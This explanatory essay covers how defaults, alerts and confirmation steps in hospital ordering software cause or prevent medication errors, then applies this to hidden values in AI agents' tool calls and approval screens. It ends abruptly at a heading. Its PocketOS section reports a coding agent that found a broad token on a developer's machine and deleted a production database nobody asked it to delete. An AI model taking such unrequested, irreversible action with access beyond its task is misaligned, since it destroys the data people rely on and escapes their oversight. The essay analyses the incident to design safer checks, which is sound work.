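Insulin is riskier, since too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. *Electronic Health Record–Based Decision-Making Support in Inpatient Diabetes Management* (Gerwer, Bacani and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of insulin order sets. In one study, after a hospital introduced structured order sets together with rules for adjusting doses, the share of patient-days with low blood sugar fell from 3.8% to 2.6%. Orders for insulin only in reaction to high readings, which guidelines discourage, fell from 72% to 26%. Another study found eight times as many insulin dosing errors with paper charts as with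 a computerized system. These systems also guided dosing or asked doctors to justify unusual orders, so the defaults account for only part of these differences.

Ready-made orders can help even when doctors are free to ignore them. *Retrospective evaluation of a computerized physician order entry adaptation*, a study summarized on PSNet, tested a "quicklist" of common children's drugs in an emergency department. Prescribing errors fell significantly, especially among regular users of the list, though they may already have been more careful prescribers. HealthExec's *CDS & CPOE ease provider stress, encourage guideline adherence* reports that order sets built to a common standard at Seattle Children's Hospital reduced mental workload and improved adherence to guidelines.

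Pre-filled values do not help everywhere. *Things I wish I knew when implementing an ambulatory antimicrobial stewardship program* describes antibiotic orders with the dose and duration already filled in for common infections. In an emergency department that used these orders and also trained its staff, the share of optimal prescriptions rose from 8% to 23%. The same orders made no significant difference in the hospital's primary care clinics.

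The most direct evidence on errors and speed comes from a randomized test in London. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, Feather, Clarke and colleagues (2024) asked 24 prescribers to write ten orders each for imaginary patients. They wrote five using the hospital's normal resources and five using a tool that took the drug and the reason for treatment, retrieved data such as the patient's weight, and calculated a dose.

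Errors occurred in 34 of 120 orders (28%) with the normal resources and 8 of 120 (7%) with the tool. The median time per order fell from 198 to 164 seconds, and 23 of the 24 participants reported a lower workload. Most of the remaining errors arose when prescribers misread details of the case, before the tool had calculated anything.

Feather and colleagues chose less familiar drugs, many of which required calculations, so ordinary orders would contain fewer errors than the test orders did. They also developed the tool they tested, and they list a company, Dosium Holdings, among their affiliations. The tool only recommended a dose, which the prescriber then typed into the ordering software. The test is strong evidence for calculating doses from a patient's own data, but it does not show what happens when software enters the dose automatically.

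### A default compared with a blank field

A blank field prevents anyone from accepting a wrong default, but it gives doctors more chances to mistype, miscalculate or forget a value. Whether a blank field is safer than a default depends on how often the default is right, how often doctors correct it when it is wrong, and how often they make mistakes entering values themselves.

Suppose a drug's default dose is right for 95% of patients, and doctors change it in only half of the cases where it is wrong. Out of 1,000 orders, 50 need a different dose, and 25 of these keep the wrong one. If the field were blank and doctors typed the wrong dose 1% of the time, there would be 10 errors. If they typed the wrong dose 5% of the time, there would be 50, and the default would be safer.

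The corrected doses can contain typing errors too. If *p* is the share of patients for whom the default is right, *c* the share of wrong defaults that doctors correct, and *e* the error rate when they type a dose, the error rate with a default is:

(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *e*]

With a blank field it is simply *e*. The formula assumes that doctors never change a correct default to a wrong dose. These are the results for several invented cases:

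| Default right for | Wrong defaults corrected | Typing error rate | Errors per 1,000 with default | Errors per 1,000 with blank field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 1% | 25 | 10 |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 26 | 50 |
| 95% | 90% | 1% | 5 | 10 |
| 99% | 50% | 1% | 5 | 10 |
| 99% | 0% | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 50% | 5% | 210 | 50 |

If a default is right for 95% of patients and doctors make typing errors 1% of the time, they would have to correct about 81% of the wrong defaults to match the error rate of a blank field. A default that is right for 99% of patients matches that rate even if nobody checks it. But doctors may check less carefully when a default is usually right, because they have less reason to look at it.

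The last row resembles the English admissions wards, where the standard dose often differs from what the patient already takes at home. In the London test, by contrast, even a mediocre default could have improved the difficult orders, because about a quarter of those written with the normal resources had a dosing error.

A blank field may also make doctors think about the value they enter. In 2022 a children's hospital began requiring a duration for every antibiotic order. *Requiring durations of therapy at the time of antibiotic order entry* (Wright, Gillon and colleagues, 2025) reports that antibiotic use for suspected infections with no identified cause then fell from 154 to 119 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days. Some of that decrease may reflect doctors labeling the reason for treatment more accurately, and total antibiotic use did not fall significantly. The researchers could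 not count cases in which a drug stopped too early by mistake, though the hospital's antibiotic team noticed no harm from this in its almost daily reviews.

Comparing error counts alone can be misleading because some errors are more harmful than others. A wrong default is usually a reasonable dose for another patient, while a typing error can multiply a dose by ten. Suppose 1 in 100 wrong defaults and 1 in 20 typing errors harm a patient. In the first row of the table, the default would then harm about 25 patients per 100,000 orders and the blank field 50, even though the default causes more errors.

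The default also changes which patients the errors affect. With a blank field in that example, every patient faces a 1% risk of a wrong dose. With the default, 95% of patients face almost no risk, and the remaining 5% face a risk of about 50%. These patients are likely to have failing kidneys, an unusual weight or a long-standing prescription for a different dose. A hospital could fill in the standard dose for patients starting a drug and leave the field blank for those who already take it.

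## Which checks catch a wrong default before it reaches the patient

In 2013 a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave a 16-year-old boy who had come in for a colonoscopy about 38 antibiotic tablets instead of one. He took the antibiotic, Septra, every day at home because a genetic disease left him prone to infections. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at the university, built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around the case. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said hospitals had been waiting for computers to end this kind of error, but a computer had helped cause this one.

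Herstek and Shelov (2021) describe a case in *Technology and Health Care Improvement* in which a doctor's first order was correct. The software had calculated an overly precise dose, and hospital policy required a rounded one, so the pharmacist called the doctor and asked her to enter the order again as 160 mg. She typed 160, but the order's unit was milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

In *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, a review of Wachter's book, Salber (2015) writes that the field defaulted to the last unit used, which came from the first order. EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, describes milligrams per kilogram as the default for children under 40 kg. Both explanations may be true, since the default for light patients could have set the unit in the first order. In EyeWorld's account the pharmacist entered the dose, but in the other two accounts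 the doctor did.

Pfizer's *SEPTRA* label lists 160 mg of trimethoprim, one of the drug's two active ingredients, in each double-strength tablet, so an order for 160 mg per kilogram comes to one tablet for every kilogram the patient weighs. Accounts of the case give either 38½ or 39 tablets, so the boy must have weighed about 38.5 kg, just under EyeWorld's limit. He swallowed 6,160 mg of trimethoprim and 30,800 mg of the other ingredient, sulfamethoxazole, in 38½ tablets.

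### From the doctor to the bedside

The software detected the overdose and warned the doctor in a pop-up after she signed the order. Herstek and Shelov say the pop-up looked much like the trivial warnings staff saw all day. Colleagues had told her to ignore the alerts, according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, and she closed this one.

The pharmacist got a warning too, and also clicked past it. The pharmacist had just asked the doctor for 160 mg and probably expected to see the number 160, which the order showed.

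A robot then picked and packed the tablets, and it only had to match the order. EyeWorld reports that Wachter thought a person doing this job might have found the quantity odd and asked about it.

The nurse found the dose odd. She had worked at the hospital for ten months, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward that night. She had previously given Septra only as a liquid or into a vein. She thought of asking the nurse in charge, who was busy, but decided against it. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program, then gave him the tablets.

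Even the boy had a reason not to object. Salber writes that his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. Staff discovered the error only when he complained of tingling and numbness, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but recovered.

The doctor, the pharmacist, the robot, the barcode scanner and the nurse were each supposed to catch a wrong order, but their checks depended on one another. The pharmacist had the doctor's signature to rely on, the robot and the scanner treated the signed order as correct, and the nurse trusted the scanner over her own doubts. If the five checks had been independent and each had missed one wrong order in ten, only one wrong order in 100,000 would have reached a patient.

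A barcode scan compares the drug and the patient with the order, so it can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient but not a mistake in the order itself. Checking a quantity requires other evidence, such as weight. *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* (Kuitunen, Niittynen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for preparing intravenous drugs that both scanned and weighed the ingredients. It found errors in 7% of preparations, compared with 0.1% when staff worked by hand and reported their own mistakes. Weighing caught 71% of the errors the system found, and scanning caught 26%.

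The nurse's deference is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even when evidence contradicts it. Wachter told GBH that people have become "so used to it being righter than we are." Herstek and Shelov point out that this bias increases as a system becomes more accurate. The scanner had rarely been wrong, so trusting it was a sensible habit and would have been the right decision on almost any other night.

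The same thing can happen when software takes over a calculation. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes ordering software that calculates a child's dose by multiplying the recommended daily dose per kilogram by the child's weight, dividing by the number of doses a day, and rounding to a measurable amount. The arithmetic is reliable, but the dose will be wrong if the recorded weight is wrong. Doctors who do the multiplication by hand have to look at the weight and may notice that a toddler supposedly weighs 25 kg, but they have less reason to look at it if they read only the final dose.

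Software can also approve an order without a pharmacist's review. At one pediatric emergency department, it did so for 32,000 of the more than 46,000 medication orders that doctors placed in a year (Todd, Thompson and Russell, 2020, *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders*).

Herstek and Shelov argue that a better default would have prevented the San Francisco overdose. Nearly everyone who takes Septra tablets takes a standard dose, so the order could have opened with the strength of one tablet already filled in. The doctor would then not have had to type a number or notice its unit.

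### Warnings that people can dismiss

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that ordering software gives them. Baysari puts the override rate at up to 95%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which examined 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, also found that staff overrode 95%, and that they recorded no reason in 37.7% of cases. Inpatient orders set off 323 alerts per 100 drugs, compared with 38 per 100 for outpatient orders.

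We can't tell from these override rates whether doctors are heeding the alerts that matter or have stopped reading them. Suppose that 2 of every 100 alerts point to a real mistake. A doctor who heeds those two and three others overrides 95% of alerts without ignoring either mistake. A doctor who heeds five alerts at random also overrides 95%, but will usually miss both mistakes.

Baysari says that most alerts are technically valid but often clinically irrelevant, so overriding them is frequently the right decision. The only way to find the mistaken overrides is to review individual cases. Reviewers in the Saudi study did this for 307 alerts and found that drug allergy alerts were the ones staff most often overrode wrongly.

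Doctors get too many alerts to read them all carefully. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, Wachter said that doctors get 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, presumably across the whole hospital, and that its intensive care monitors produce 2.5 million. According to PSNet, alert fatigue gets worse as people see more alerts, but few studies have measured how much harm it causes.

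Error reports may understate that harm. Wachter mentions an analysis that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. In PSNet's *New Insights Safety and Health IT*, he argues that the true share is probably higher. If a doctor ignores a correct warning on a day with 57 other warnings, whoever reports the error may blame the doctor and not mention the software.

An alert can also reach the wrong person. Baysari and her colleagues watched doctors on ward rounds and found that the one who saw the alert was often not the one who had chosen the drug. The alerts also did not lead junior doctors to ask their seniors about them. A junior doctor entering a senior's decision may not know enough to respond to the alert, and closing it is quicker than asking the senior.

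Some hospitals make alerts harder to dismiss by requiring doctors to enter a reason. One eye doctor told EyeWorld that he always enters the same one, "Benefit outweighs risk." In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied alerts at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that required a password to override. A doctor can type a stock phrase or a password without looking at the dose.

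Reducing the number of alerts is probably more useful. Baysari recommends starting with only a few types of alert, because hospitals find it hard to agree later on which ones to remove. Linking alerts to laboratory results and showing pregnancy warnings only for pregnant patients would also remove many irrelevant alerts. In the San Francisco overdose, a warning reserved for doses many times the maximum would have had a much better chance of being heeded, because staff would almost never have seen it before.

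### A click or a few typed characters

The most informative trial of confirmation concerns the open patient record, which doctors rarely think of as a default. An order goes to whichever patient's record is open, so a doctor with the wrong record open orders for the wrong patient without typing anything incorrect. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* estimates that fewer than one in 1,000 orders are for the wrong patient. A rate just under that would still mean about 600,000 such orders a year in the United States. In emergency departments the rate may be as high as two per 1,000.

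Wrong-patient orders are hard to count because they look like any other order. Adelman and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched hospital records for cases where a doctor placed an order, cancelled it within ten minutes, and placed the same order for someone else within the next ten minutes. They investigated 223 of these "retract-and-reorder" events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. The method has since become one of the two most common automated ways of finding such errors, according to Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*.

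Adelman and colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. The first group ordered as usual. The second group saw a box with the patient's name, sex and age at the start of each ordering session and clicked to confirm them. The third group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering.

The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions. Compared with ordering as usual, the click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing the identifiers reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Both groups were shown the same facts about the patient, but clinicians had to find the patient's age to type it, whereas they could click without reading. An approval prompt for an AI agent's command resembles the weaker check, because it also asks for a click on something already filled in.

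Typing the patient's identifiers still left about 60% of the errors in place. One likely reason is that the open record shows the patient's name and age, so a doctor who has opened the wrong record can copy them without thinking about the patient the order was meant for.

The measure also misses the most dangerous errors, those that nobody notices, because it counts only errors that a doctor notices and corrects within minutes. The trial therefore shows that typing prevented more of the errors that doctors catch quickly. Typing probably prevented some of the others too, but this method cannot confirm that.

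Requiring doctors to enter the intended patient's age and sex can catch a wrong-patient order when two patients have similar names. Hospitals often record a newborn under the mother's name, and *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a doctor who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn boy after mistaking his record for his mother's. The names were nearly identical, but the mother's age and sex would not have matched the boy's record. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* reports that wrong-patient orders were significantly more common in neonatal intensive care than on general children's wards, and that a targeted intervention reduced them.

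Photographs may also reduce wrong-patient orders, without asking doctors to do anything. In a study of 2.56 million orders for 71,851 patients, displaying the patient's photograph at the top of the record was associated with significantly fewer such orders. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds at a group of children's hospitals. That matches the result for typing, but the evidence is weaker because nobody assigned photographs at random. Patients with a photograph on file may have been in the hospital longer, for example, so staff may have known them better.

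A photo of the patient's face works well as a check because a doctor who has met the patient recognizes it instantly. Doses have no equivalent, although a picture of 38 tablets next to the order might have worked almost as well.

### What confirmation costs

In Adelman's trial, the click took about half a second per ordering session and typing took 6.6 seconds. Suppose that one session in 1,000 involves the wrong patient, and that each check reduces all such errors by the percentages in the trial. The costs would then be as follows:

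| Check | Time per session | Wrong-patient sessions per million | Time spent per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1,000 | none |
| One click | 0.5 seconds | 840 | 52 minutes |
| Typing identifiers | 6.6 seconds | 600 | 4.6 hours |

Typing prevents two and a half times as many errors as clicking, but takes about five times as much of the clinicians' time per error prevented. Replacing the click with typing would take about 1,700 more hours per million sessions and prevent 240 more errors. That is seven hours for each additional error prevented, which is more than the average for typing.

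Seven hours of typing, spread over thousands of sessions, seems reasonable for preventing a potentially fatal mix-up, but would be excessive for correcting the time of a vitamin tablet. The calculation also assumes that typing stays effective. If doctors had to retype every field of every order, they would probably become quick at copying, and the typing would prevent fewer errors for the time it took.

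### Orders that the software blocks

A hard stop doesn't depend on anyone reading a warning. Some infusion pumps allow a direct comparison with softer warnings because their drug libraries include both soft dose limits, which a nurse can override, and hard limits, which a nurse cannot. Kuitunen and colleagues reviewed studies without a comparison group in which between 4.8% and 14% of soft alerts led to an averted error. In a simulation, nurses using these pumps dealt correctly with 75% to 79% of doses beyond the hard limit, compared with 38% on conventional pumps.

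Even a hard limit works only if the nurse selects the drug from the library. In the studies that Kuitunen and colleagues reviewed, 62% to 98% of infusions used the library.

The best-known trial of a hard stop in ordering software involved the same antibiotic as the San Francisco overdose. This antibiotic can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, 2010). In one group, the software blocked orders for either drug if the patient was already taking the other, and the clinician had to contact a pharmacist to get the order through. The other group followed the hospitals' usual procedures.

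The stop made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. They did not order it again within ten minutes after 111 of 194 blocked orders (57%), compared with 20 of 148 orders (14%) in the comparison group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The People's Pharmacy's *Safer Prescribing Still Elusive* reports that some patients went without an important drug for up to three days because the prescriber became distracted.

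If the doctor means to call the pharmacist but another patient needs attention, a blocked order can disappear from view, like the antibiotics that stopped automatically in Pennsylvania. Keeping blocked orders on a list of unfinished tasks might have avoided some of the delays.

The trial did not establish whether the stop did more harm than good. If the difference between the groups was due to the stop, it prevented about 85 risky combinations and delayed treatment four times. It would then have done more good than harm if more than about one in 20 of those combinations would have caused harm as serious as a delay. The researchers could not have known the actual proportion, and continuing to block treatment that patients needed would have been hard to justify.

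For the drug methotrexate, a hospital can combine a default with a hard stop that applies only to daily orders. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take a low dose once a week, while some cancer patients take it more often. Because most tablets are for daily use, doctors sometimes order methotrexate daily by mistake, and patients have died as a result. In its *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, recommends that software default to a weekly schedule for oral methotrexate, and that a hard stop require the prescriber to verify a suitable cancer diagnosis before ordering it daily.

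The weekly default handles the common case without any effort from the doctor. Accepting it by mistake is also safer than wrongly choosing daily, since a cancer patient who gets too little methotrexate for a few days is usually in less immediate danger than an arthritis patient who gets seven times the intended dose. The stop appears only when someone changes the schedule to daily, so most doctors will seldom see it.

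Requiring a cancer diagnosis should also cause less delay than the stop in Philadelphia. A doctor treating leukemia already knows the diagnosis and can enter it immediately, whereas the Philadelphia doctors had to reach another person. But the recommendation is based mainly on reports of fatal errors, not on a randomized trial. A doctor in a hurry could still pick a cancer diagnosis from a list just to get past the stop, unless the software checks it against the patient's record.

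### Typing a value from memory or from the screen

Adelman's trial is good evidence for having people supply a value themselves, but typing a value does not by itself make a check independent. In a fatal digoxin overdose described in CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), the error passed through several people who each entered or copied the dose. Digoxin is a heart drug that is dangerous even slightly above the normal dose. The patient's home medication list gave the dose as 0.0625, with no unit, and nobody checked the list during medication reconciliation. By the time the patient reached a rehabilitation facility, the dose was ten times too high.

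The facility's software did not accept milligrams, so the doctor there converted the dose to micrograms. The conversion was correct, but the starting figure was wrong, and the order came to 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The pharmacist typed the dose into the pharmacy's system, got a warning that it exceeded the daily maximum, and overrode it without calling the doctor, although hospital policy required the call. A nurse then copied 625 micrograms onto the medication chart. The doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse each derived their figure from the one before.

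The San Francisco doctor also retyped her order, at the pharmacist's request, and the error arose when she did. Asking her to type the dose once more would not have caught it, because 160 was the number she intended, so she would have typed it again and the entries would have matched. The error was in the unit, which she had not typed.

A question about the result would have revealed more. If the software had asked how many tablets the boy should take, she would have answered one, but the order came to 38½. The boy could have answered too, since he took one tablet at a time at home.

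## Where an agent's command gets values nobody typed

The San Francisco doctor typed the number 160, and the software supplied the unit. An agent's command can pick up values in the same way, and at more points, because it passes through several programs before it takes effect. To show where, this section uses an invented command that deletes a volume, a virtual disk that a cloud company rents out, often to hold a database.

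Companies usually run at least two copies of a system, including production, which customers use, and staging, where developers try out changes. Cloud companies call each copy an "environment". Production and staging are "deployment environments" here, because "environment" can also mean the settings of the machine on which a command runs.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete the volume left over from last month's staging test. The host shows this call for approval:

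```
delete_volume
  volume_id: "vol-7f3a"
```

The developer recognizes the ID and approves. This code then runs:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def delete_volume(volume_id: str, grace_hours: int = 0) -> str:
    environment = os.environ["CLOUD_ENV"]
    return cloud.delete(volume_id, environment, grace_hours)
```

The second line sets the grace period, during which someone can undo the deletion, to zero hours unless the call specifies another number. The third line takes the deployment environment from a setting on the developer's machine, which is still "production" from yesterday's work. The last line sends the command to the cloud company. In this invented service, a volume has the same ID in staging and production but holds different data in each, and deleting a volume also deletes its backups.

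The developer approved one value, and the action ran with four:

| | Effective value | Value source | Shown for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | vol-7f3a | the model | yes |
| Grace period | zero hours | the tool's code | no |
| Deployment environment | production | the environment (a setting on the machine) | no |
| Backups | deleted with the volume | the server | no |

### Values the model chooses

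The tool requires a volume ID, but the developer only described the volume, so the model has to find the ID. It will probably list the volumes and pick the one that best fits the description. If two fit, it may pick one without asking the developer.

The approval screen can show the ID because the ID is an argument in the call. But a Model Context Protocol call has no standard field for where a value came from, so the host can't determine from the call whether the user or the model chose the ID. The ID also means little to anyone who hasn't memorized it.

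Such codes are common in MCP calls. In the July 2026 version of the standard, a server cannot rely on the connection to carry over information from earlier calls. In the standard's example, a shopping server returns a code for each new basket, and the model includes that code whenever it adds an item. The approver can therefore see a basket code in the call, where the server might otherwise have used a hidden "current basket". But the standard advises against codes with a readable structure, because they are easier to guess, so the approver can't tell from the code which basket it refers to.

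The model may also fill in optional arguments. If it had written a grace period of zero into the call, the host could have shown that value too. A model's guess is easier to display than a default in the tool's code, even though the default is more predictable.

### Values in the tool's code

Python, the language of the example, supplies the zero only after the developer has approved the call. The model could leave the grace period out because the function has a default for it. In the Model Context Protocol's official Python kit, a parameter with a default stops being required. The kit generates the tool schema from the function's signature, the line that lists its parameters, as Model Context Protocol documentation explains. The main part of the schema for `delete_volume` would look like this:

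```json
"properties": {
  "volume_id":   {"type": "string"},
  "grace_hours": {"type": "integer", "default": 0}
},
"required": ["volume_id"]
```

A host receives this schema, so it could add the grace period to the approval screen, but the standard doesn't call for this. Its advice to show a tool's inputs is meant to prevent data from leaking to a server, and a value missing from the call can't leak.

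The host cannot find the deployment environment in the schema, because the schema covers only the function's signature and the function looks up the environment in its body.

Another layer of software can remove the grace period from the schema as well. FastMCP, a kit for building and adapting MCP tools, lets a developer hide an argument and set its value in advance:

```python
transform_args = {"grace_hours": ArgTransform(hide=True, default=0)}
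```

The argument then disappears from the schema, but the function still receives the value. FastMCP's examples are a secret key and a random request number, which are both reasonable to hide. But the same line of code can hide a grace period, leaving the host with only the volume ID to show. FastMCP can also generate a new hidden value for each call, so the value doesn't exist yet when the user approves.

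### What "default" means in a tool schema

A default listed in a schema is only a note. MCP schemas use JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data, in its 2020-12 version unless they name another. The specification, JSON Schema (2020), groups `default` with titles and descriptions as annotations, meaning information for documentation and user interfaces. It recommends but does not require that the default satisfy the schema's own rules, and it does not instruct software to insert the default when a value is missing.

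JSON Schema's official guide, *Annotations*, states that validation, the step that checks data against a schema, does not fill in missing values. According to the guide, people typically use `default` to express that omitting a value means the same as supplying the default. The schema's author is therefore asserting how the tool behaves, and validation does not check whether that assertion is true.

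A test schema from the Go programming language project requires a piece of text to have at least four characters but sets its default to "bad", which has three. A correct validator accepts data in which the text is missing. If the validator inserted the default, the data would no longer fit the schema. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for jsonschema, a Python validator, gives this problem as one reason for leaving data unchanged. It also shows developers how to add code that inserts defaults, so two programs can treat the same schema differently.

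The bug report *Required properties with default values are treated as optional during validation*, by endrit-gjocaj, describes a validator that mistakenly accepted data without a required field because the field had a default. If a developer made the deployment environment a required field so that nobody could omit it, but the field also had a default, that validator would not catch the omission.

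In the deletion example, a call with only a volume ID passes validation, and the grace period of 0 comes from the function's signature. If a developer writes the schema by hand and sets the default to 48 while the function still has 0, the call also passes. A host that displays defaults from the schema would then show a 48-hour grace period for a deletion that takes effect at once, which is worse than showing nothing. The Python kit avoids this mismatch by generating the schema from the signature, but it doesn't control what the cloud company's server does with the value.

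### Values the server adds

The tool's code contains nothing about backups. It passes the command to the cloud company's server, which applies a rule that varies by company. OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, keeps a volume's snapshots (saved copies) unless the caller sets an option named `cascade`, according to Virtuozzo's *Deleting volumes*. But *Backups*, from the hosting company Railway, warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." A developer used to OpenStack could approve a similar command on Railway and wrongly expect the backups to survive.

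A server's default can also determine whether a command has any effect. Google offers agents a tool for querying its BigQuery databases. The tool has an optional dry-run setting, which reports what a command would do without doing it. The setting is off by default, so a call that omits it runs the query. The approver can see the query and the project that pays for it, but no line shows that the call will actually run the query.

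A host can show a server's default if the tool's schema lists it, as Google's does, but many schemas omit such values. Glama's directory of MCP tools includes *volume_delete*, a real tool for deleting Railway volumes that closely resembles the invented one. Its only parameter is the volume ID, and according to the directory's review, its description omits whether the deletion is irreversible. The tool's code, which Glama reproduces, sends Railway only the ID, so Railway alone determines the grace period. If Railway changes that period, the same approved call has a different effect, even though the tool is unchanged.

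### Settings on the machine

Many command-line programs take missing values from the machine's settings, much as the invented tool does. For example, a developer links Railway's program to a project once, and later commands that omit the project, deployment environment or service use the linked one, according to Railway's published source code. Before deleting a volume, the program shows a confirmation prompt with the volume's name, but not its project or deployment environment.

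When a user attaches a volume to a service on Railway, the confirmation names both. In July 2026 a customer complained on Railway's forum that the attach command had suggested a "random service" (Anonymous (2026), in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*), but the customer could see which service it was.

An agent may never see either question. If it runs the program in the background, where nobody can answer a prompt, the program won't delete anything unless the command includes `--yes`, which skips the confirmation. The host's approval screen might then show `railway volume delete --volume data --yes`, without the deployment environment. To add it, the host would have to look up the linked project, and a general-purpose host is unlikely to be programmed to find where Railway keeps that setting.

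Railway's program does have one useful safeguard. It stops with an error if a command names a project but no deployment environment, so it never combines that project with an environment from the settings.

### What the credential allows

Servers accept a command only with a credential, usually a token, a long string that works like a password. The token limits what the command can reach, though it doesn't fill in missing arguments. If the token had worked only for staging, the invented deletion would have failed instead of reaching production.

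Railway's *Public API* describes three types of token. An account token covers everything the customer can access, a workspace token covers one team's projects, and a project token covers one deployment environment of one project. A customer who selects "No workspace" when creating a token gets an account token, the broadest type. According to *Improve global auth token handling and errors* (cadeljones, 2026), Railway's command-line program reads its token from the machine's settings, where one variable holds a limited token and another holds a global one. The same command can therefore have broader access on one machine than on another.

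Approval screens should not display a token, because anyone who sees it can use it. They could display what the token allows, but the host often doesn't have that information. The token may be stored in a file that only the tool's code reads.

Services can use the credential to limit what an agent can do before anyone has to approve an action. The Model Context Protocol lets a server list only the tools that the caller's permissions allow, so the server need not show a delete tool to an agent with a read-only credential. The database company Snowflake has introduced a separate limit on agents' permissions, described in *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026). An agent can then do only what both this limit and the user's role allow.

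### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The database was on a Railway volume, and Railway's server carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. Neither company's account mentions anyone approving the command on the agent's side.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway token on the developer's machine and used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. The command was `volumeDelete`, with a volume ID as its only argument. The API ran it immediately and offered no way to undo it, although customers who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

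Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

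When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible account that may not match what led to the command. The command itself is better evidence, and it did not specify a deployment environment.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that it was an account token. Crane writes that every Railway token has unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious and the easiest way to create a token gave it too many powers.

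Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab on where a token can be used, because a token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. It also supports Crane on what a token can do there, because Railway offered no token limited to managing web addresses. A token for managing the live site's addresses would presumably have had to cover production, including its database. Even in August, when a customer asked on the forum for a read-only token to give to an agent, the accepted answer was that Railway had none (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*).

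The backups seemed to be gone too, and Crane believed Railway stored them in the deleted volume. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups in Railway's system, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate copies elsewhere in case a data center fails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not told Crane whether it could recover anything. On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

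There was no approval screen, so hidden defaults did not mislead anyone into approving the command. Most approvers would probably have rejected it just for the word "delete" in a task about a credential. The defaults would have mattered more if the developer had asked the agent to remove a staging volume. An approver would then have expected a deletion, and could not have told from the long ID in the command that the volume held the production data, that the deletion was immediate, or that the backups would disappear from view.

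### The same default eleven days earlier

A customer, apparently not using an agent, had already lost a production database because the API had no grace period for deletions. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) described a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. On April 13 the customer used `volumeDelete` and deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

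The employee correctly pointed out that the API's documentation described the deletion as permanent, but customers had reason to expect otherwise. In March 2025, Railway introduced a 48-hour delay for deleted projects (Railway, 2025), and that August it added one for volumes. In *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025), Railway told customers that a deleted volume "won't vanish instantly" and did not say that this applied only to the dashboard. Anyone who had read that announcement, or had restored a volume in the dashboard, could easily assume that the API worked the same way.

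After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour grace period as dashboard deletions. A staff member explained on the forum that dashboard deletions had long had a grace period, which the API command had bypassed (sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on May 1.

### Conflicting accounts of the new grace period

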